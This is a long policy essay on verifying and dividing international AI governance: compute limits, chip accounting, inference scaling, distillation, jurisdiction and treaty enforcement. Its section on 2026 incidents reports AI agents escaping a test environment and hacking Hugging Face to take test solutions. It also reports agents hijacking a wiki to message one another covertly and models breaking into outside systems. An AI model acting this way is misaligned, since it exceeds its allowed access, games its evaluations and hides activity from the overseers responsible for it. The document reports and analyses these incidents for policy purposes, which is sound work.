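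Remote checks could also help to prove where chips are. A server sends a chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that the software and a few dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and rates this method as near-term. Versions that would withstand serious tampering need more research. A rough location could show that a chip had left the country, but not that it had moved to another building in the same city.

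Power use helps to find large data centres but reveals little about small ones. The 2022 model BLOOM took about 4 × 10²³ FLOP to train, so under MIRI's rules its developers would have needed permission and supervision. According to Ansari, the training used about 3,600 kWh a day. That is an average of 150 kW, about as much as 125 American homes use. Power data also cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published estimate of how many false alarms power monitoring would produce.

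Physical inspection needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say that inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. The main constraint is labour, so an international body might leave routine visits to national regulators and recheck a random sample of sites. If it rechecked 10% of sites every quarter, it would have about a 34% chance of visiting a given site with false records within a year. That is a reasonable deterrent to keeping unregistered chips for years, but a poor way to catch a three-day training run unless the site keeps records that nobody can alter afterwards.

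Spot checks also require a competent national regulator. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put the annual budget of the main US federal body for testing AI at $15 million, against almost $90 million for its British counterpart. At 2025 prices, the whole American budget would buy about 480 H100s. To check a run of 10²⁶ FLOP by repeating 1% of it, the agency would have to use all of those chips for two months. China has several regulators with broad powers over technology companies but, according to Lee and Hedlin, no single specialised body for AI safety.

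Some American critics of arms control also think American courts would hold companies to a treaty, while the Chinese government would let its companies ignore it. *Local detours on a narrow path* agrees that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or incentives to uphold even national law consistently. But it points out that IAEA inspectors already work in China alongside two national nuclear bodies, both within ministries led by the Communist Party, and that this has produced a working system of technical verification. The precedent supports putting international inspectors alongside national ones, but it doesn't show that a national regulator could do the job alone.

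### What the chips are running

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. For billing, cloud companies already record which chips a customer rents, for how long and with what connections. These records don't cover chips a developer owns, and each provider sees only its own customers. Software can also classify a job from its use of power, network and memory. Ansari reports tests in which such software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who wants to disguise the work.

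Proof of training offers stronger evidence. During a run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and gives inspectors a hash of each copy, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. Inspectors later choose a few intervals between saved copies at random, repeat the training steps in each, and check that they get the same result. If the results match, inspectors can be fairly confident that the run happened as declared. Ansari considers the method promising but still in need of research and development. The method also doesn't show what all the other chips were doing during the run.

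A meter inside each chip could answer that by counting operations. H100s already have counters, but Nvidia designed them to find software faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If they had started in 2026, the meters would be widespread between about 2031 and 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about one design, a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case attached to an existing chip. In 2024, they thought a version could be ready for use in less than two years.

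Whether monitoring is possible today therefore depends partly on how much access governments would allow. Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI says that the United States lacks the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped (Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*). *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, by the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026), argues that governments can constrain frontier development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Scher and Thiergart's account partly reconciles these views. They say that most of the technical methods need years of work, but that physical access to data centres can often substitute for them. Scher and colleagues accordingly would give inspectors continuous access to the chips at first, and expect to need fewer inspections once secure meters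 exist.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

A chip register cannot reveal chips that nobody registered, and the inspections in Iraq before 1991 had the same weakness. Governments look for undeclared sites with satellites, heat sensors, intercepted communications and spies. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute in other countries without those countries' cooperation. An international body would depend on governments for most of this information and would have to judge it carefully, since a government might pass on only what hurt its rivals.

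A secret frontier project would also need many engineers, any of whom might reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, some of which, such as whistleblower programmes, rely on people instead of hardware. Scher and Thiergart expect these programmes and staff interviews to work well, because people can report things that chip meters don't record, such as a project's purpose.

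An international office could receive tips from whistleblowers, but only national law can protect them from dismissal or prosecution. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection for AI staff could win large majorities in both houses after the November 2026 elections, though Congress has not yet passed it. An engineer who reported a secret Chinese government project to foreigners would take a much greater risk. Whistleblowing would therefore probably reveal more about American violations than Chinese ones, which gives the United States another reason to insist on inspections.

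### The same chips train models and serve customers

An operator can use a data centre full of H100s to train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon, whereas a uranium enrichment plant only enriches uranium. To show that no forbidden training took place, the data centre's operator has to show what the chips were doing instead.

Scher and Thiergart call the basic method compute accounting. A data centre registers its chips' activities, inspectors verify as many as they can, and the operator then argues that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out such a run, or more than 99% at a site with 100,000 chips. Most of those hours may be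 used to serve hospitals, banks, software companies and people asking a chatbot about their health.

The agreement could therefore leave the rules on deployment entirely to national law and still require inspectors to observe deployment. Governments might accept this if the inspectors had no power to act on what they saw, but a company may worry less about the inspectors' powers than about a competitor learning who its customers are.

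The distinction between training and inference is also less clear than the accounting requires. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task are inference, but their results are used to train it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies record whether the output of each inference job is used in training. A treaty would need a similar rule, or developers and inspectors could disagree in good faith about how much compute a training run used.

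Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, AI companies would log all their computing, divide it into work that advances AI capabilities and work that does not, and publish the totals. A disclosure might cover two weeks, describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities category, and go to an outside auditor. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers.

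An international body could sample all logged work in the same way, in proportion to the compute each job used. At a site with 100,000 chips, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 2% of the site's total compute over two weeks. Thirty samples would have about a 45% chance of including part of the run, and inspectors would need about 150 samples to raise that chance to 95%. They would also have to recognise the sampled work as part of such a run.

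The proposers do not think their basic method would withstand serious attempts to mislead auditors, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error at the 100,000-chip site would be 4.3 million chip-hours a month, enough for six runs of 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a sixteenth of a run of 10²⁶. The method could therefore be accurate enough to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP but far too inaccurate for a limit of 10²⁴.

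In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) adds that auditors must establish that a company has no chips outside the accounts. He thinks nearly every proposal to slow AI development needs both checks, including those that restrict only internal deployment or require particular safety measures. The same audit system could serve both national rules and an international limit, which would save money but make the two harder to separate. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the United States might regulate first and extend the rules abroad later. American auditors would then have tested the methods before anyone asked China to accept them.

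Government computing is the hardest to open to inspection. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* (2026) observes that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking it could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Negotiators could exempt military data centres, as Euratom exempts material for defence. But 10,000 exempt chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, so the limit would bind only civilians unless the exemption were very small.

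### Limiting what inspectors learn

National regulators could see everything and pass on to the international body only totals, hashes and the samples it selects. In the version that *Proving the Negative* describes, national law would require companies to keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare these with the chip inventory and ask for limited access if something looked wrong. This is close to the firewall that Trager and colleagues propose for aviation-style certification. It protects companies well if the regulator is honest, but the other country cannot be sure from the totals alone that the regulator is honest.

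Another method is to repeat the sampled work in a data centre that both sides trust, so that inspectors get the result without taking away the code or weights. Scher and Thiergart consider such a facility "a tall order", because each government would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the building or its equipment. IFP recommends that the United States coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre, which would at least show how much of the problem engineers can solve.

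Secure areas inside chips could remove the need to move any data. A program running there would check the work and report only whether total training compute stayed below the limit. The H100 has such an area, but according to Ansari, current versions don't support jobs spread over many chips, which include every frontier training run. China would also have to trust security keys that an American company had built into the chip, and the United States would have to trust the keys in Chinese chips. Publishing the design would help, though each side would still want to test sample chips for hidden changes.

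Inspectors could learn even less if the hardware made large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A 500-token answer is about 2 kilobytes of text. In a conventional training run for a model with 400 billion parameters, the chips exchange about 800 gigabytes of corrections after each batch. A slow connection could easily carry the answers but not the corrections, so nobody would need to read the code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would suffice, but Ansari considers limits built into the chips speculative and warns that new training methods need much less communication.

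An October 2026 working paper by more than two dozen researchers goes further, proposing a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips suited only to inference. Co-author Wesley Holliday says these chips would restrict the operations needed for training (Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*). Members of the group also suggest building an approved model's weights into the chip (Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*). Such chips already exist, but they are unattractive while new models keep replacing old ones.

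Replacing training-capable chips with chips that can only run models would solve much of the confidentiality problem, because an inspector could check the type of chip and ignore what customers did with it. But this would take years, since countries would have to retire the training-capable chips they already own, and inspectors would have to monitor those chips in the meantime. If the new chips ran only approved models, someone would also have to approve the models, and an international body that did so would gain more power over deployment than any inspector of training runs would need.

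Some information would leak even if filtering succeeded. *Proving the Negative* warns that a series of simple reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's data centres are, especially when combined with satellite images and hiring data. Better AI would extract more from the same records, even years after they were collected. The article therefore calls for "filterability", meaning that the inspected country should be able to verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. It considers this unproven for frontier computing against a determined government. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* is more optimistic that developers will be able to prove claims such as "only inference, not training", and reports that pilot projects are under way.

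### Matching the limit to what inspectors can verify

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative* recounts that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept, not a technical calculation. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive inspection.

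Negotiators on AI could similarly choose a limit that is easier to verify. The proposers of the hardwired pause argue in Mint that training a model well beyond OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that a country would struggle to disguise this for so long. At that scale, production records, power data and occasional inspections might be enough to verify the limit, and most customers' work could stay private. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require inspectors to account for almost everything large data centres do. MIRI would answer that the higher limit permits the models it wants to prevent, and anyone who shares its view of the danger will think the loss of privacy is worth it.

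Monitoring cannot give governments a reason to enter either bargain. Martin and Kelly argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China (*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, 2026). *Proving the Negative* is more cautious, arguing that if a lead in frontier AI could bring a lasting advantage, the country in front would have little reason to let inspectors in. A government that believes it is ahead may therefore reject even a monitoring system that works.

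## Where limits on training reach into deployment

If the United States and China accepted a limit on training compute that inspectors could verify, separation by subject would let each country regulate the use of AI as it liked. That would work only if the dangers that worry other countries come from the training runs that the limit covers. But developers now add much of a model's capability by other means, and in 2026 several models broke into other organisations' computer systems while their developers were testing them.

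### Capability from outside the main training run

Reinforcement learning counts as training, but inference can account for most of its computation. Suppose the hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters attempts 10 million tasks and uses 20,000 tokens on each. The attempts take 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer then trains the model on the best tenth of them, which takes another 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. MIRI's drafts ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP. The developer has used about half that limit if only the updates to the model count, but about twice the limit if the attempts count too. Some of the attempts could even be work for paying customers, so the same computation would both serve customers and help train the model.

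A developer can also get more out of a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each task. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines the consequences for regulation in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025). He gives a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training compute + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference.

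With 10,000 times the usual inference compute, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that MIRI would allow, would perform roughly like one trained with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This assumes that multiplying inference compute by 10 improves performance as much as multiplying training compute by 10^0.7, or about 5. The exponent of 0.7 is uncertain, and the studies behind it suggest anything from 0.5 to 1, which would put the equivalent training compute between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ FLOP.

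This is practical for a few important problems. A 500-token answer from the 400-billion-parameter model takes one chip about a second, so spending 10,000 times as much inference on the answer would take that chip less than three hours. Doing the same for a million questions a day would take more than 100,000 chips. Heavy inference therefore suits someone with one valuable target better than a company with millions of customers.

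Ord mentions two limits on the method. Many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference adds nothing, although developers are raising these plateaus quickly. The gains also vary by task, and are largest where someone can check the answer objectively, as in mathematics and programming. Hacking is another such task, because an attacker usually finds out at once whether an attempt has worked.

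Ord wrote when reports suggested that larger training runs were bringing disappointing gains. Developers have since trained models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so growth in inference has added to growth in training, not replaced it. A treaty could change that, because developers who may not use more compute for training will have a strong reason to use it for inference. The limit itself would then cause the shift from training to inference that Ord describes.

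Ord points out that existing thresholds identify dangerous objects, while a threshold that also counted inference would depend on how someone was using the object, so the same model's legal status could change with its use. He suggests instead a lower training threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP rather than 10²⁶, for models that developers have post-trained to benefit from heavy inference. The rule would still apply to training, but someone would have to judge whether the post-training had that effect.

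Developers can also make the gains from inference permanent by training the model on the results. The Go program AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind described in 2017, began with random play. It searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move, which made it play better than it did without search. The developers then trained the model to predict the moves it had chosen with search, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, the latter being about the level of a human professional. Ord thinks a similar cycle might greatly speed up progress in language models, but says it could also stall early. If it worked, a developer could run it internally, and outsiders might not know how capable the best models had become. He therefore recommends that governments require developers to disclose their current capabilities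 and their immediate plans.

### Distillation across borders

Training one model on another's outputs, called distillation, can take very little compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its large R1 model, to train smaller models from Alibaba and Meta. It reported that one of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a model of the same size had reached 47%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, each pass through them took less than 10²¹ FLOP, under a tenth of the compute at which MIRI's supervision would begin.

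The two models can be in different countries. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of collecting millions of answers from its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. These are claims by competitors, but nobody disputes that the method works.

When a developer sells access to its model, a developer in another country can use the model's outputs as training data. The seller can make this harder by checking who its customers are, limiting how much they use the model and hiding its detailed reasoning. These are all deployment decisions, so under a strict separation by subject, the international body could limit the foreign developer's training run but could not ask the seller's government to protect the outputs that made the run so productive.

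### The same model with different safeguards

The software around a model also affects what it can do for a user. Some software lets the model search the web, run programs or divide work among many copies of itself, while other software restricts it. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, built on the same model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

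An inspector of training runs would have seen a single model. The developer's classifiers and customer lists determined whether a stranger could use it to attack a bank's computers, and the developer could change both at any time without a new training run.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

A developer may have a model for months before the public does. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it in 2023. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers around the world.

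OpenAI (2026) said that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it had never intended to release. It was testing their hacking ability with its product safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they took the solutions to the test. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that about 700 agents, all running on the two models, joined the attack. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and it had alerted the authorities before anyone knew that the models were OpenAI's (IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center*).

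The models had also used substantial inference to find a way out. The attack therefore combined heavy inference, many agents working together, and a developer's decision about safeguards, none of which a training limit covers.

The behaviour behind the July attack emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The research organisations METR and Redwood Research analysed the attack, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of the earlier weeks.

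In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the takeover (The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems (Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*). Including the Hugging Face attack and the Australian health statistics service that an OpenAI model entered in June, there were at least six incidents in a few months, none of which began with a customer.

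### Who had jurisdiction

An international body that limited only training compute would have had no decision to make in July, because the models were being tested rather than trained. A limit as low as MIRI's would very probably have prevented the attack, because the models could not have been trained under it. A limit set just above today's largest training runs would have allowed both models to be trained, so it would not have prevented the attack. The broader authority that OpenAI proposed in 2023 could have inspected the company's tests, but only if it treated an internal evaluation as a form of deployment.

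The United States had the most practical power because OpenAI's staff and most of its computers are there. American authorities can question the people involved and order changes. But the main federal law against hacking applies to people who access a computer intentionally, and OpenAI did not intend its models to leave the test environment. The United States also has no licensing system for internal deployment that could have let a regulator examine the safeguards beforehand.

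The European Commission has gone furthest in claiming authority over a foreign developer's tests. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. But the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and ties the duty to report serious incidents to market access, as Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI's prototype never reached any market. The legal position may differ for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already offering it in the EU.

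A Commission official argued that the Act does not apply to a model during testing but does once the model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls this a broad interpretation that could lead to the first court cases between the Commission and the companies. It also departs sharply from separation by subject, since the Commission's jurisdiction would depend on where the effects occurred, not on the model's stage of development.

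Even if the Commission is right about the law, its penalties are poorly suited to such cases. It can restrict access to the EU market, but this has little effect on a prototype that nobody is selling. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Such a fine is a serious threat to OpenAI, which sells other models in Europe, but would be much less of a threat to a developer that did no business there.

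The Commission also has trouble finding out what happened. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies do not always know what their agents are doing (ECO). OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki, but the Commission would not say when. The EU's code of practice for these models gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm. The Next Web observes that neither deadline clearly covers unintended model behaviour that causes no measurable damage.

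### Open weights

A government that lets a developer publish a model's weights makes that decision for every other country too, and it cannot be reversed. Users can also remove many of the model's safeguards with a little further training, so a developer that publishes weights cannot do what Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, giving the public a restricted version and trusted partners a fuller one. A training limit would not stop a developer from publishing a model trained just below it.

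Ord sees less reason for concern if a model needs a great deal of inference to perform well, because anyone who downloads it must pay for the chips to run it. This makes the weights less useful to customers and criminals alike. It is much more reassuring about a lone attacker than about a government or a large criminal group. Cheaper chips and better methods would also weaken the protection after the weights had become public.

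Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face, the company's security team was already using its own open-source models to contain the attack and reconstruct what had happened. An international ban on all open weights would take such tools away. A ban only on models above a certain capability level would be easier to justify, but an authority would have to measure a model's capability before release, because it could not correct a mistake afterwards.

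### The June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A national government can also make a model unavailable worldwide. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

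The government was worried because Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On 26 June the government allowed more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. The government had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

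Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. But if the result is correct, the order took an American product off the market while the same capability remained available from a Chinese product that the US government did not control.

The order was legally a trade restriction, but for the models' users it was a decision about deployment. Foreign governments had no part in it, and their citizens lost access without a hearing. The order's literal wording also excluded the British government's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. An international limit on training would not have removed the power to issue such an order.

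The case for keeping the power national is that a government may need to use it quickly. The US government acted within three days of the release, and an international council would probably have taken much longer. But the need for speed doesn't excuse failing to explain the decision, and according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wants a transparent process set out in law. An international agreement could require a government that uses the power to notify other governments and give them reasons, without giving them a veto.

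### Matters that countries can keep

Many other rules are much easier to set country by country. If France forbids employers to use a hiring tool that discriminates against women, the law protects applicants in Lyon even if the United States has no such rule, because the employer, the applicant and the court are all in France. The same is broadly true of rules on misleading advertising, automated management of workers, and liability when a hospital relies on a faulty AI diagnosis. A country can enforce its own standards in these areas without the consent of the country where the developer trained the model.

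The EU has made a similar division internally. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models, some systems that model developers build themselves, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities enforce the AI Act's rules for other systems, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. Most employers and hospitals that use AI therefore deal with an authority in their own country.

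Content rules are harder for one jurisdiction to enforce alone. From early December 2026, the EU bans AI services that "undress" people in photographs without their consent. The campaign group AI Forensics found that seven of the nine image-editing models Hugging Face promoted most heavily could do this, according to the Swiss news agency SDA's *Hugging Face*. European authorities can act against the platform, but some users will already have downloaded the models. The ban is still worthwhile even if other countries don't adopt it, because the EU can punish offenders and protect victims in Europe. Countries with different views about permissible images can keep their own laws.

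Another reason to keep these matters away from an authority that deals with catastrophes is that, in practice, it might give them too little attention. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission against devoting all its enforcement resources to hacking and loss of control and neglecting fundamental rights (Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable*, 2026). An international body would face the same temptation, because a discrimination case would rarely seem as urgent as a model that had escaped human control.

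### Drawing the line at cross-border effects

These examples suggest a better boundary than the one between training and deployment. International rules could cover activities with serious cross-border effects at any stage, and countries could regulate the rest. The international rules would then cover open weights and dangerous internal tests, which separation by subject leaves out, while hiring tools and medical liability would remain under national regulation.

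International law has long used a test of this kind. In the Trail Smelter case, fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged crops and forests in Washington State. The tribunal ruled in 1941 that a state may not allow its territory to be used in a way that causes such injury in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. It also imposed detailed operating rules on the smelter. The principle works, but establishing the facts took many years of damage, and the remedy was international regulation of a single company's plant.

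For AI, the test needs to be limited to serious effects abroad, because almost any online service has some effect there. Even the July attack is less obviously international than it looks. One American company's models broke into another American company's systems, and Europe was affected mainly because European developers rely on Hugging Face. Under a test based on where the damaged computers were, the attack might count as domestic.

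Eight decisions would then divide roughly as follows.

| Decision | Who could hold it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute a training run may use | International body | An exemption for one country would push its rivals to train more |
| Whether reinforcement learning and distillation count towards the limit | International body | Different counting rules would create different limits |
| Whether a developer may use a highly capable model internally | National regulator, under an international minimum standard | Harm can cross borders, but the home regulator has the daily access |
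| Whether a developer must report an escaped model | International duty, with national regulators collecting the reports | Foreign victims need a warning, and national law can compel the company |
| Whether a developer may publish a model's weights | National regulator, up to an international ceiling on capability | Everyone can use the weights and nobody can recall them |
| Whether a developer may sell access to a model on its own servers | National regulators, with international rules for the gravest capabilities | Most effects are local, and the developer can withdraw access |
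| Whether to cut off foreign users | Developer's home government, with a duty to notify others and give reasons | An emergency may require action within hours, but users abroad bear much of the cost |
| Whether employers, hospitals and shops may use AI for a particular purpose | Country where they use it | The people affected and the courts are there |

The decisions on internal use, open weights and sales all depend on what a model can do, and training compute is too rough a guide to capability. Somebody has to test the model and decide whether the results are serious enough for the international rules to apply.

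The June dispute shows how much judgement this involves. The US government responded to a method of getting around Fable 5's safeguards with an immediate ban, while Anthropic called the same method a minor finding. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a common scale. It would rate how far a method takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. These criteria are sensible, but two competent regulators could easily disagree on all of them.

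Safeguards complicate the judgement further. Anthropic trained a new classifier to satisfy the government. It blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests from people writing ordinary software. An international body that set the strictness of such a classifier would also be deciding how useful the product was to programmers, the sort of choice countries wanted to keep for themselves. These decisions can also affect training. Under Belfield's proposal, a national regulator unhappy with a model's test results could require more post-training before release, but an international limit might forbid the extra compute.

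An international ban on developing superintelligence would avoid most of these judgements. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, called for one in Persuasion in June 2026, with each participating country enforcing it on its own territory. He considers export controls and tests before release inadequate because developers might lose control of a superintelligent system. If he is right about that danger, a ban on development is better than a well-designed release rule. But governments would still need a way to recognise forbidden work before it succeeded, and the ban would not cover the models that attacked Hugging Face, which were far from superintelligent.

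A more modest solution would divide the judgement itself. The international body could list the dangerous capabilities and specify the tests, while national regulators applied the tests to particular models and chose the safeguards. The tests would have to state how much inference a model may use, and with which tools, because a model that fails a task with an ordinary amount of inference might succeed with 10,000 times as much. Testing would also need its own rules. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of this kind, which OpenAI was running with safeguards off to measure the models' full ability.

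## Ruling on a violation and acting on the ruling

Someone has to decide whether the evidence from tests and inspections proves a violation. Under separation by function, an international body would make that decision and leave punishment to states. Governments may well accept an international body that rules on violations more readily than one that punishes them. The risk is that a government can ignore a ruling if no other government is willing to act on it.

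### Proof, votes and deadlines

A ruling must name an accused party, because a finding that an unidentified developer trained an illegal model does not oblige anyone to stop. It must also rest on evidence that the accused can see and answer. This is difficult when the evidence comes from an intelligence agency, which may choose to lose the case rather than reveal its source.

The standard of proof determines how sure the body must be. A criminal court wants proof beyond reasonable doubt, while many civil courts ask only whether a claim is more likely true than not. UN fact-finding missions often use "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower still. The right standard depends on what will follow from the ruling. If p is the probability that a violation occurred, L the harm from ignoring a real violation and H the harm from acting against an innocent party, the body should act when

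p > H / (H + L).

Suppose that ignoring a real violation would be nine times as harmful as wrongly switching off a data centre for three days. A 10% probability of a violation would then justify switching it off. A wrongful air strike might do as much harm as ignoring a real violation, which would raise the threshold to 50%. Many disputes about the standard of proof for AI are disagreements about how harmful a missed violation would be. Someone who thinks that one could end in human extinction will accept even weak evidence as grounds for drastic action.

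A treaty needs a low standard of evidence for inspections and a much higher one for sanctions. Suppose monitoring software catches 95% of data centres that violate the treaty and wrongly flags 5% of those that comply. If 2 out of 1,000 data centres are violating it, the software will flag about 52, of which about 50 comply. Inspectors should visit all 52, but a flag alone is not enough evidence to sanction any of them.

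Whether an inspection happens can depend as much on the voting rule as on the evidence. If a council must vote to open an inspection, the accused country can block it with just enough allies to prevent a majority. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires a vote to stop one. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site in another member country, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Members have been reluctant to use this power, and none requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

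### A state's breach and a company's breach

Under international law, a company's acts normally count as its government's only if the government directed or controlled the company, or later adopted the acts as its own. Otherwise the government is responsible only for its own failures, such as not regulating the company properly.

MIRI's annotated treaty prohibits governments from training above the limit themselves and from permitting anyone in their jurisdiction to do so. Suppose a company deceives a competent regulator and trains an illegal model. The government has broken the treaty if its duty is to prevent every such run, but not if its duty is to make reasonable efforts.

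Rivals will want the stricter rule, which holds a government in breach even if it didn't know about the run, because a government that had secretly helped would also claim it was deceived. But that rule would give a government a reason to hide an illegal run it discovered. The annotated treaty requires the government to halt and report the run, and under the stricter rule the report would automatically prove its own breach. A better rule would treat a prompt report as a defence, and a government that knew and did nothing as a violator.

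It is hard to prove what a government knew when the evidence is on territory it controls. The International Court of Justice faced this problem in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The court inferred that Albania must have known about them because it kept a close watch on the strait, and held it responsible for failing to warn ships. An AI tribunal could similarly infer that a government knew about a large data centre connected to a state-owned electricity grid, but it probably could not infer the same about 16 chips in a warehouse.

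The distinction also limits whom the body can question. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) points out that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 193 member states and great technical expertise but cannot make a private company in San Francisco hand over its safety tests. The OPCW can ask the US government for them, but the government would need its own legal power to get them. A body that rules only on states will often depend on the accused government to collect the evidence against a company.

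### The test-ban organisation: evidence without a verdict

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, member governments, rather than the organisation that monitors nuclear tests, judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The organisation operates more than 300 stations worldwide that record seismic and sound waves or measure radioactive particles and gases. Its staff in Vienna analyse the data and send them to member governments. The organisation cannot yet send inspectors to a suspected test site, because the treaty has never entered into force. Several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

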